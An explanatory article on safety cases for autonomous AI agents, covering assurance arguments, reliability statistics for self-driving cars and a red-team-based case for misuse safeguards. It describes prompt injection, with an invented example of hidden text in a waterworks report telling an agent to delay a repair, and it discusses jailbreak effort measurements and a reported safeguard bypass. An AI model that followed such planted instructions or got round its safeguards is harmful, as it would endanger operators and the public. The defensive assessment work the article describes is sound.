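# Safety cases for autonomous AI agents in regulated industries

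## Safety cases, AI agents and adversarial testing

A safety case, which engineers also call an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs a hazardous system, such as a reactor, an oil platform or railway signalling, writes the case, and an independent assessor or a regulator examines it before deciding whether the system may operate. AI companies and government institutes have more recently adopted the method for AI systems, including agents, which plan and take actions through tools with little or no human approval of each step. Outsiders can attack an agent through the material it reads, so its safety case has to include the results of tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The method was developed for machines that fail by accident, so it is an awkward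 fit for systems that people attack deliberately.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

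Safety cases are often written in claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) form. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a claim as an assertion that can be verified with appropriate confidence. One example is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence consists of facts, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

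Take an invented example. A water company wants an agent to read engineers' reports and schedule pump maintenance at a treatment works. The top claim is that the agent is safe enough to do this without a person approving each order. Three sub-claims support it:

- The agent cannot shut down so many pumps at once that the supply fails, because a separate control unit refuses any such order. The evidence is a test of that unit with every combination of pumps.
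- In ordinary use, the agent does not leave a dangerously worn pump running. The evidence is a year of old reports, replayed through the agent, with engineers checking the schedules.
- An outsider who plants false instructions in a report cannot get the agent to postpone an urgent repair. The evidence is the record of a hired team that spent a month trying.

The argument linking these sub-claims to the top claim is that the agent can endanger the supply in only these three ways. If the agent can also endanger it by ordering the wrong spare part, all three sub-claims may be true and the top claim false. The evidence for the sub-claims also varies in strength. A works has a finite number of pump combinations, so testing them all settles the sub-claim about shutdowns. A month of failed attacks is much weaker evidence, because the next attacker may try something the hired team did not think of.

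The other common notation is Goal Structuring Notation, which draws much the same tree but calls the claims "goals" and the evidence "solutions". AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions both notations and is unsure how much structure suits AI, since most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments. ONR tells its inspectors to look for a logical argument supported by evidence and not to insist on any notation.

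### Where safety cases came from

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other industries adopted them after their own disasters. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation on the British continental shelf without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham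 crash, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

Under a prescriptive standard, the regulator lists what to build and the company shows that it complied. A safety case regime instead has the regulator set a goal and requires the company to explain why its system meets it. For Buhl and colleagues, the difference is a focus on outcomes, so a company that has followed the design rules, or tested with the best available techniques, still has to show why the result is safe enough. This approach suits a fast-moving technology because rules written for the last generation of systems soon become outdated. However, the assessor must judge an argument, which takes more skill than checking a list.

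The evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their reputation suggests. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found signs of a substantial reduction in risk, at an estimated cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. But only nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Managers also complained about paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because the evidence is conclusive. They also accept that safety cases can decay into bureaucracy, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed. Bureaucracy is still a concern in the nuclear industry, where safety cases began.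 In June 2026 the nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two of its guides with a single simpler one. According to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to return to documents that operators use to run a plant safely, rather than ones they produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

### How safe is safe enough

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Acceptable risk is the amount of risk the decision-maker knowingly tolerates in return for the system's benefits.

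One way to set that amount is with a number. In an illustrative sketch for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. British safety law has no single numerical limit and instead requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. A company weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. So a measure can cost more than its benefits are worth and still be compulsory. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously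 is not.

Cases between the extremes take judgement, and HSE inspectors mostly decide them by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, as AI agents are, inspectors expect the company to follow whatever practice exists and then work out from first principles whether it could reasonably do more. HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has met its legal duty to reduce risks to ALARP.

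Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, such as keeping a train from pulling away with its doors open. The rail figures below are from Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Integrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for the international railway industry. The right-hand column converts them into years of continuous operation.

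| Level | Tolerable hazardous failures per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

A level belongs to a function in a particular application, so a supplier who advertises "a SIL 4 product" is misusing the term. What the level governs is how rigorously people must design, check and document the work. That rigour is there to catch systematic failures, meaning mistakes in the specification or the code that recur whenever the same conditions do. (Random failures, such as a component wearing out, are easier to put a number on.)

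*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) points out that the railway standards treat systematic failures as impossible to quantify, yet print failure rates beside the safety integrity levels (SILs), so buyers naturally expect to get those rates. Short tried to check those rates against experience. The SIL 4 signalling equipment for which figures existed had run for about 710 million hours without a known accident, which suggests at most about 1.4 accidents per billion hours. That is reassuring, but an unsafe failure that hurts nobody may never reach the public record, and Short knew of two or three such failures at first hand.

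Testing a system before it enters service cannot show that it meets the strictest safety targets. Abbott Risk Consulting estimates that a supplier would need around 10 billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about a million years, to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Confidence that a system meets such a target therefore rests largely on how it was built.

### What an agent changes

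Developers of large AI models find out what a model can do after training it, rather than building it line by line to a specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that reviews 112 earlier studies, treats this as the main difference from classical practice. Classical engineers specify a system precisely, search for its hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis (which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes), show that the design meets the specification, and then leave it alone until the next design change.

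Four features of agents make the difficulty worse. The first is that an agent's task is open-ended. The control unit in the waterworks example can take only a few actions, but an agent assigned to maintain the pumps may do so in ways that nobody has listed, and analysts cannot assess hazards they have not identified.

The agent also has access to tools, meaning other software it can operate, such as a database, an e-mail account or a scheduling system. With tools, an error in the model's output can lead to a wrong action. Adding a tool changes what the agent can do even if the model stays the same, and Lee and colleagues count expanded tool access among the changes that invalidate old evidence.

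Agents are also exposed to untrusted text. They read e-mails, web pages and reports by people the operator does not control, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow.

Frequent updates can leave an AI agent's safety case out of date. The company that runs the agent often rents the model from a supplier, which may change it without notice. The company is then running a different system from the one that passed the tests. Nuclear operators also revise their safety cases when they modify a plant, and ONR expects a full review at least every ten years, but those operators control the modifications and know when they happen.

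Safety engineers have long dealt with probabilities, human operators and equipment that drifts from its design, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They argue more narrowly that with AI, much of the uncertainty arises after the design is finished, and they propose renewing the claims and evidence with every version. That seems right, though it is expensive if the evidence requires skilled people to spend a month attacking the system.

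### Accident and attack

A safety case needs to treat accidental failure and attack separately, because the arithmetic behind failure rates works only for accidents. According to Short, a software fault lies dormant until some condition triggers it. The operator does not know when that will happen, so the failure looks random, and a rate per hour fairly describes it. Abbott Risk Consulting allows engineers to claim a failure rate for simple software directly from testing, provided that the test inputs were random and the pattern of use in service will be similar.

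An attacker breaks both conditions. Suppose that one input in a billion makes an agent do something dangerous, and that the agent receives one input per second. In ordinary use, the bad input will turn up by chance about once in 32 years. An attacker who searches for it and finds it can send it repeatedly, and to every other copy of the agent. No amount of trouble-free ordinary use limits how often this can happen. Railway engineers have begun to address the problem in their own rules. The 2026 edition of the European standard for electronic signalling, which sets the format of a railway safety case, covers cybersecurity alongside physical security, according to *EN 50129:2026* (2026), a summary by the standards seller iTeh.

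The evidence about attacks has to come from adversarial testing, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. A team that does this is called a red team. One of its main techniques against agents is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. At the waterworks, a tester might use white text on a white page in a contractor's report to tell the agent that the repair to pump 3 can wait. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which they got the forbidden result. This rate means little without the attack budget, which is the number of queries and the testers' time, money and knowledge.

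It also matters whether the testers were adaptive, meaning that they knew or learned the defence and changed their attacks to suit it. A filter that blocks a fixed list of a thousand known injections scores perfectly on that list, but it may still fail the first time someone rewords one.

When a red team fails to break a system, the result shows only that the team found no way to do it. AISI says this result deserves trust only with a further argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. In CAE terms, the claim that an agent resists planted instructions needs a second claim about the red team that planted them.

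Carmakers, railways, armed forces and AI companies have all had to argue that their systems are safe using tests that could not cover everything. Their attempts bear on three questions. How do test results enter the argument, and which claim do they support? How much evidence is enough when the next attacker may be better than the last red team? And where does approval practice fail, given that it was developed for machines that do not change after approval?

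## What failure-free driving proves about self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have tried to use extensive driving as evidence that a machine-learning system is safe. Few people try to deceive these cars, which makes them a good case for studying what a long run without accidents can prove when nobody is attacking the system.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no influence on the next. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p left standing satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

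p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose a tester wants to show that a system fails at most 1% of the time. Setting p to 0.01 and solving for n gives a little over 298, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to make the same claim.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean the system is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before anyone tested it.

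### 275 million miles

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated from this rate that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

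Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at a little over 220 million in March, so at that pace Waymo would have passed RAND's figure in July.

Those miles did include a death, though. On 19 January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. The Waymo was not at fault, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. But the human death rate also includes crashes in which a blameless driver was waiting at a light, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

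The record is much stronger for injuries, because they happen often enough to measure. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. Other people caused many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by another driver.

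The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, independently reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, although in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

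There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, at least on the streets where they operate, but the evidence about deaths is still limited. Waymo uses a safety case, rather than this record, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. It then uses crash figures to check that decision.

### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Road deaths are more frequent than deaths on railways and aircraft. At the strict end of SIL 4, the bound requires three billion hours without a failure, and Abbott Risk Consulting's estimate was higher.

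Two papers made the general argument in 1993. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that tests long enough to establish very low failure rates would be impossible to carry out. They also showed that engineers can't avoid this testing by building several versions of the software. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, multiplying the three figures gives one in a billion, but the result is valid only if the versions fail independently. Showing that they do, at such low rates, takes as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

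In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of a million more hours without failure, they must already have seen a million. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as the program's design or the way engineers built and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this evidence would be enough to support the most extreme reliability targets.

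### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing is not enough, an assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine it with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. But nobody knows how likely every possible failure rate is, so the assessor has to guess at parts of the prior. Those guesses have little effect on the posterior when the test data include many failures, but they can determine it when there are none.

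Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, it works like this:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. For example, they are 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal of being a hundred times safer than a human driver. They also set a floor, here one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since even perfect software cannot stop a tyre from bursting.
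2. Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. The method considers all of them.
3. The assessor chooses the claim to test, for instance that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.
4. The method finds the prior that leaves the least confidence in that claim after the test results. If there have been no deaths, this prior puts the whole 90% on a car that only just meets the goal, and the other 10% on a car that is only just worse than a human. Those two cars are the hardest to tell apart by driving them.
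5. The assessor reports the posterior confidence from that worst prior. Every other prior that fits their beliefs would give at least as much.

If θ is the assessor's initial confidence in the goal, ε the death rate at the goal and p the rate in the claim, then the confidence after n clean miles is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the driving must roughly double those odds, which takes 69 million failure-free miles. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, so the driving must multiply them by 171 to reach 95%. That takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

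The table sets these results beside RAND's method. The figures for one death come from putting a single death into the same formulas.

| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's method | 275 million | 435 million |
| CBI, 90% confident at the start | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| CBI, 10% confident at the start | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

One death lowers confidence in the car so much because it changes which prior is the worst. Under the new worst prior, a good car would be almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior is the least favourable one that the assessor's evidence allows, not the assessor's own opinion. It also differs from claim to claim,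 and Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses one claim's worst prior for another will reach too optimistic a conclusion.

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million is justified only if the assessor has good grounds for being 90% confident at the start that the car meets its engineering goal, and road testing cannot supply those grounds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and contains no machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. They also show that no amount of failure-free driving will support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the car is safer than that. The method is practical for modest targets. Suppose a farm vehicle must fail at most once in a thousand miles and is built to a goal ten times stricter.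 If the assessor starts out 90% confident that it meets that goal, it needs fewer than a thousand failure-free miles.

### New versions and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles span several cities and years of development. Zhao and colleagues ask how much of the earlier record still counts as evidence after such changes.

Suppose version A has driven 69 million failure-free miles, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no road testing. If they are 99% sure, B needs about 19 million failure-free miles of its own. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

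This happens despite A's good record because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking that A met its goal, such as the verified backup system, but knows B only by comparison with A. There is a 20% chance that B is worse than A, and under the worst prior, B falls just short of the target in every such case. Past a certain point, more failure-free driving by A even makes it harder to show that B meets the target, because an extraordinary record suggests that A was exceptionally good, and B may not be. A company that wants to update its software often should therefore repeat the direct checks on each version rather than rely on the general impression that updates are improvements.

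### When clean results stop helping

The bound and the version of CBI described so far both assume that trials are independent, but real trials often are not. A car that drives into a storm may make several mistakes in a row, and a thousand miles on an empty road in fine weather are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor allow for some doubt that test results are independent. Its model adds a second unknown, the chance that a failure immediately follows another. If this is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. One example is a safety system that acts only on demand. The assessor is 75% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000.

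Every clean test adds confidence if the assessor has no doubt that the test results are independent, but with even a slight doubt, confidence rises and then falls. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, with a 1% chance of clustering, confidence in the claim peaks at about 97.5% after some 54,000 clean tests, then drops to 79% by 300,000 and to about a third by 500,000.

After enough tests without a failure, the results start to look too good. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed at least once in 500,000 fair tests, but a system given only easy tests could keep passing forever. The program that generates the tests may never produce the dangerous inputs, or the program that checks the results may miss failures. The longer the run without a failure, the more likely these explanations become relative to the explanation that the system is reliable.

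In another of their examples, the system has passed 100,000 tests and the assessor wants a bound on its failure rate that holds with 99% confidence. If the tests are independent, the bound is about one failure in 21,000 demands. A doubt of about a third of one per cent about that independence weakens the bound to one failure in ten.

A few failures can help build confidence in a self-driving car, because they show that the tests can detect failures and that the results are not all copies of one another. If a long run without failures follows, confidence can eventually come close to certainty, though this may take a great many tests.

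The exception to this decline is software that might contain no faults at all. Clean tests never reduce confidence in it, because a perfect system remains a good explanation for a clean run of any length. It is reasonable to hope that a reactor's shutdown logic is free of faults, because it is simple. Salako and Zhao do not extend that hope to the software in self-driving cars, which relies on machine learning and is known to fail.

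### Records with missing detail

All these methods also assume that the record is complete. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad examine what happens if the log shows that a failure occurred but not what kind. They consider a monitor that either lets the driving software proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger.

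Distinguishing between kinds of failure makes no difference to the analysis until the first failure occurs, but then it matters a great deal. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the analysis accounts for the kind of mistake, the assessor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as if it treats all failures alike. With weaker starting beliefs, the assessor's confidence drops to zero and no amount of failure-free operation can restore it.

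This happens because a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor fails only by braking needlessly, so one missed danger shows that this monitor is not good. To reject that view, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors occasionally miss dangers, and many assessors will not have it. When the log doesn't give the type of failure, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. An agent's log that records only "task failed", without separating a harmless refusal from a harmful action, would call for the same treatment.

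Even a detailed log may not show whether the monitor was right. If it brakes and nobody is hurt, there may have been no danger. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if it had not braked, so part of the record comes from a model. Salako and Muhammad leave the resulting errors out of their calculations.

### The assumption an attacker breaks

All of this assumes that the tests resemble the conditions the system will meet. More precisely, Salako and Zhao require the chance of generating a given test to equal the chance of the same case arising in real use. Engineers call this pattern of use the operational profile. Waymo's record meets the requirement for the places where its cars already drive, because the record comes from real use there. It provides little evidence about driving in snow, which rarely falls in any of those cities. The comparison with human drivers also leaves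 out freeways, and Quartz reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance.

These gaps are manageable because the weather doesn't depend on the car's weaknesses. A company can list the conditions it has tested and keep its cars out of the rest. But when an attacker studies the system and then picks the input, the chance of a dangerous input is no longer a property of the environment that anyone can measure in advance.

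Sampling attacks instead of miles does not make the bound valid. If a red team makes 299 attempts on an agent and all of them fail, its operator can claim that at most 1% of attacks will succeed only if the 299 were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. Nobody has a list of those attacks to sample from, and they change once attackers learn what the defence blocks, as happened with twelve published defences. The attempts are also not independent. If the team has never heard of a certain technique, all 299 will miss it, and another 10,000 by the same people may miss it too. Salako and Zhao found that in this case clean results eventually count against the claim.

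The other evidence that CBI uses is more robust. The exhaustive test of the control unit at the waterworks remains valid regardless of who gives the order or why, as long as the attacker cannot access the unit itself.

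## A safety case built on red-team results for misuse safeguards

A red team can record how much work each successful attack took, though it cannot sample attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a skilled tester needs weeks to get past an AI model's safeguards, most amateurs will give up before they succeed, and a developer can try to estimate how many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds a complete safety case on this idea and is the fullest published example of using red-team results in a safety argument. AISI, one of the institutions behind the paper, summarizes it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and presents it as one of several possible paths.

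The case concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold T, which might be a number of expected deaths or a sum of money per year. It can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous, because tests have confirmed that it isn't.

Each attacker is a novice, defined as an individual with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and uses separate filters to check both requests and answers. It also verifies users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) and updates the system every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks.

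### From hours of effort to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. Red-team members then try to get useful answers to as many as they can. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). The result is a curve for each red-team member that shows how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

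Some safeguards, such as account bans, are easier to test separately. If the developer kept banning testers, the testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. So the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their record for each ban they would have received. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

The daily safeguard updates also need adjusting for the test, because a tester who finds a jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests before the next update. Experts judge that a real novice could use at most three answers a day, so during the test the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

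The curves then go into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of the time t that novices are willing to spend, and p(t) their chance of success after that time, the yearly risk is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world with no assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is the difference. The red team's results determine p(t) for the safeguarded assistant:

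p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a novice needs answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the number of days they need to get past the safeguards for all r requests. A novice can reach the same chance of success as with an unprotected assistant, but E(r) days later.

Suppose the safeguards triple the time a novice needs to misuse the assistant. A novice who persists for three months then gets only as far as they would have in one month with an unprotected assistant.

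| Time the novice persists | Number of novices | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 25 | 0.4% | 8% | 1% |
| Six months | 5 | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.45 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.25 successes a year, compared with 3.5 for the unprotected one. If each success did $10 million of damage, T would have to be above $2.5 million a year for the developer to release the safeguarded assistant.

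The formula can underestimate the risk when safeguards are very strong. It assumes that novices keep trying to get past the safeguards however long this takes, so their calculated chance of success can fall below what it would be without the assistant. In reality, they would stop using it. A developer should use the higher of the two chances, because otherwise the calculation will treat the assistant as preventing attacks.

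### The structure of the argument

In claims-arguments-evidence form, the top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above T. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route. The evidence is experts' assessment of tests of what the assistant can do.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below T. This claim has three parts:
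  - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise. The evidence is its written policies.
  - The tests and the uplift model overstate the risk over the next month, if they err at all. This requires realistic requests, a capable red team, test safeguards no stronger than the real ones, and an assistant that behaves the same way under test as in use.
  - The resulting estimate is below T.
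- The developer will keep the safeguards or improve them. The evidence is again its policies, along with a judgement that no outsider is likely to want to remove the safeguards and be able to.

The red team's measurements support only the second part of the second claim. Most of the other evidence is expert judgement or the developer's own commitments. A policy shows that the developer intends to respond within a month, but not that it can. Clymer and colleagues suggest practice drills before release, and the results would be better evidence.

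### Whether the red team is good enough

The case requires red-team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, to have similar resources, and to be strongly motivated. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. None of them may own shares in the company, since shareholders might want the release to go ahead. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others. It also runs a public competition that pays only for fulfilled requests. Testers can attempt the requests in any order, which real attackers usually cannot do, and they can buy jailbreaks on the black market.

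These are sensible measures against novices, but they would not support a claim about a criminal group or a state. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that automated tests, expert red teams and trials with human volunteers each assume a different kind of attacker, which limits the conclusions they can support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the red team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools as factors that can change the results significantly.

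Several groups now measure the effort needed to break safeguards on real models. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although testers eventually broke every system. Davies co-authored the safety case and leads a red team at AISI. In May 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

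*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money instead. Its testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but they broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Even the $14,000 result would not be enough for Clymer and colleagues' case, because their novice may have more than twice that much to spend.

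### Where the other numbers come from

Experts estimate the number of attempts, novices' persistence and the damage from each success. Attacks of this kind are rare, so there is little data to check the estimates against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a method intended to make such estimates more disciplined. Experts follow a structured process and give a range and a most likely value instead of a single number. Modelers then run many simulations to see how the uncertainties combine.

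But suitable experts are scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models, about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, it used language models instead. Their estimates looked reasonably close to the experts' in the ransomware model, but that is the only model where the two can be compared.

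Experiments can help estimate one input, the chance that a novice succeeds with an unprotected assistant, but the results so far depend heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The results were less dramatic in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory, which concluded that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people. Participants with and without access to the models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer that relied on the first experiment would calculate a much higher risk than one that relied on the second, and both results will quickly become outdated as models improve.

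Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that it is more useful than no model, and that developers can allow for the uncertainty by choosing cautious values. They acknowledge that an overly cautious model will keep raising false alarms and impose needless burdens on companies. Their approach also leaves open who decides what counts as cautious, since the developer writes the case and picks the experts.

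### When a successful method spreads

A novice doesn't need to be as skilled as the red team if someone else publishes a universal jailbreak. The time needed to get past the safeguards then drops to almost nothing for everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that testing continue after release. The red team keeps searching for months, monitors social media and black markets, and adds its findings to the uplift model. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

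To check that a month is short enough, they simulate the worst case, in which novices begin their attempts at random times and the safeguards stop working completely on a chosen date. With the example parameters, the risk takes three months to reach T, because novices still need a long time to finish their projects. The choice of a month is arbitrary, and they say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

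The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. This is doubtful, since a widely shared method can draw in new ones. In the model, risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so a surge in attempts would shorten the three months.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company shut the model off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a method for bypassing the safeguards.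 It said a demonstration of the method had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass.

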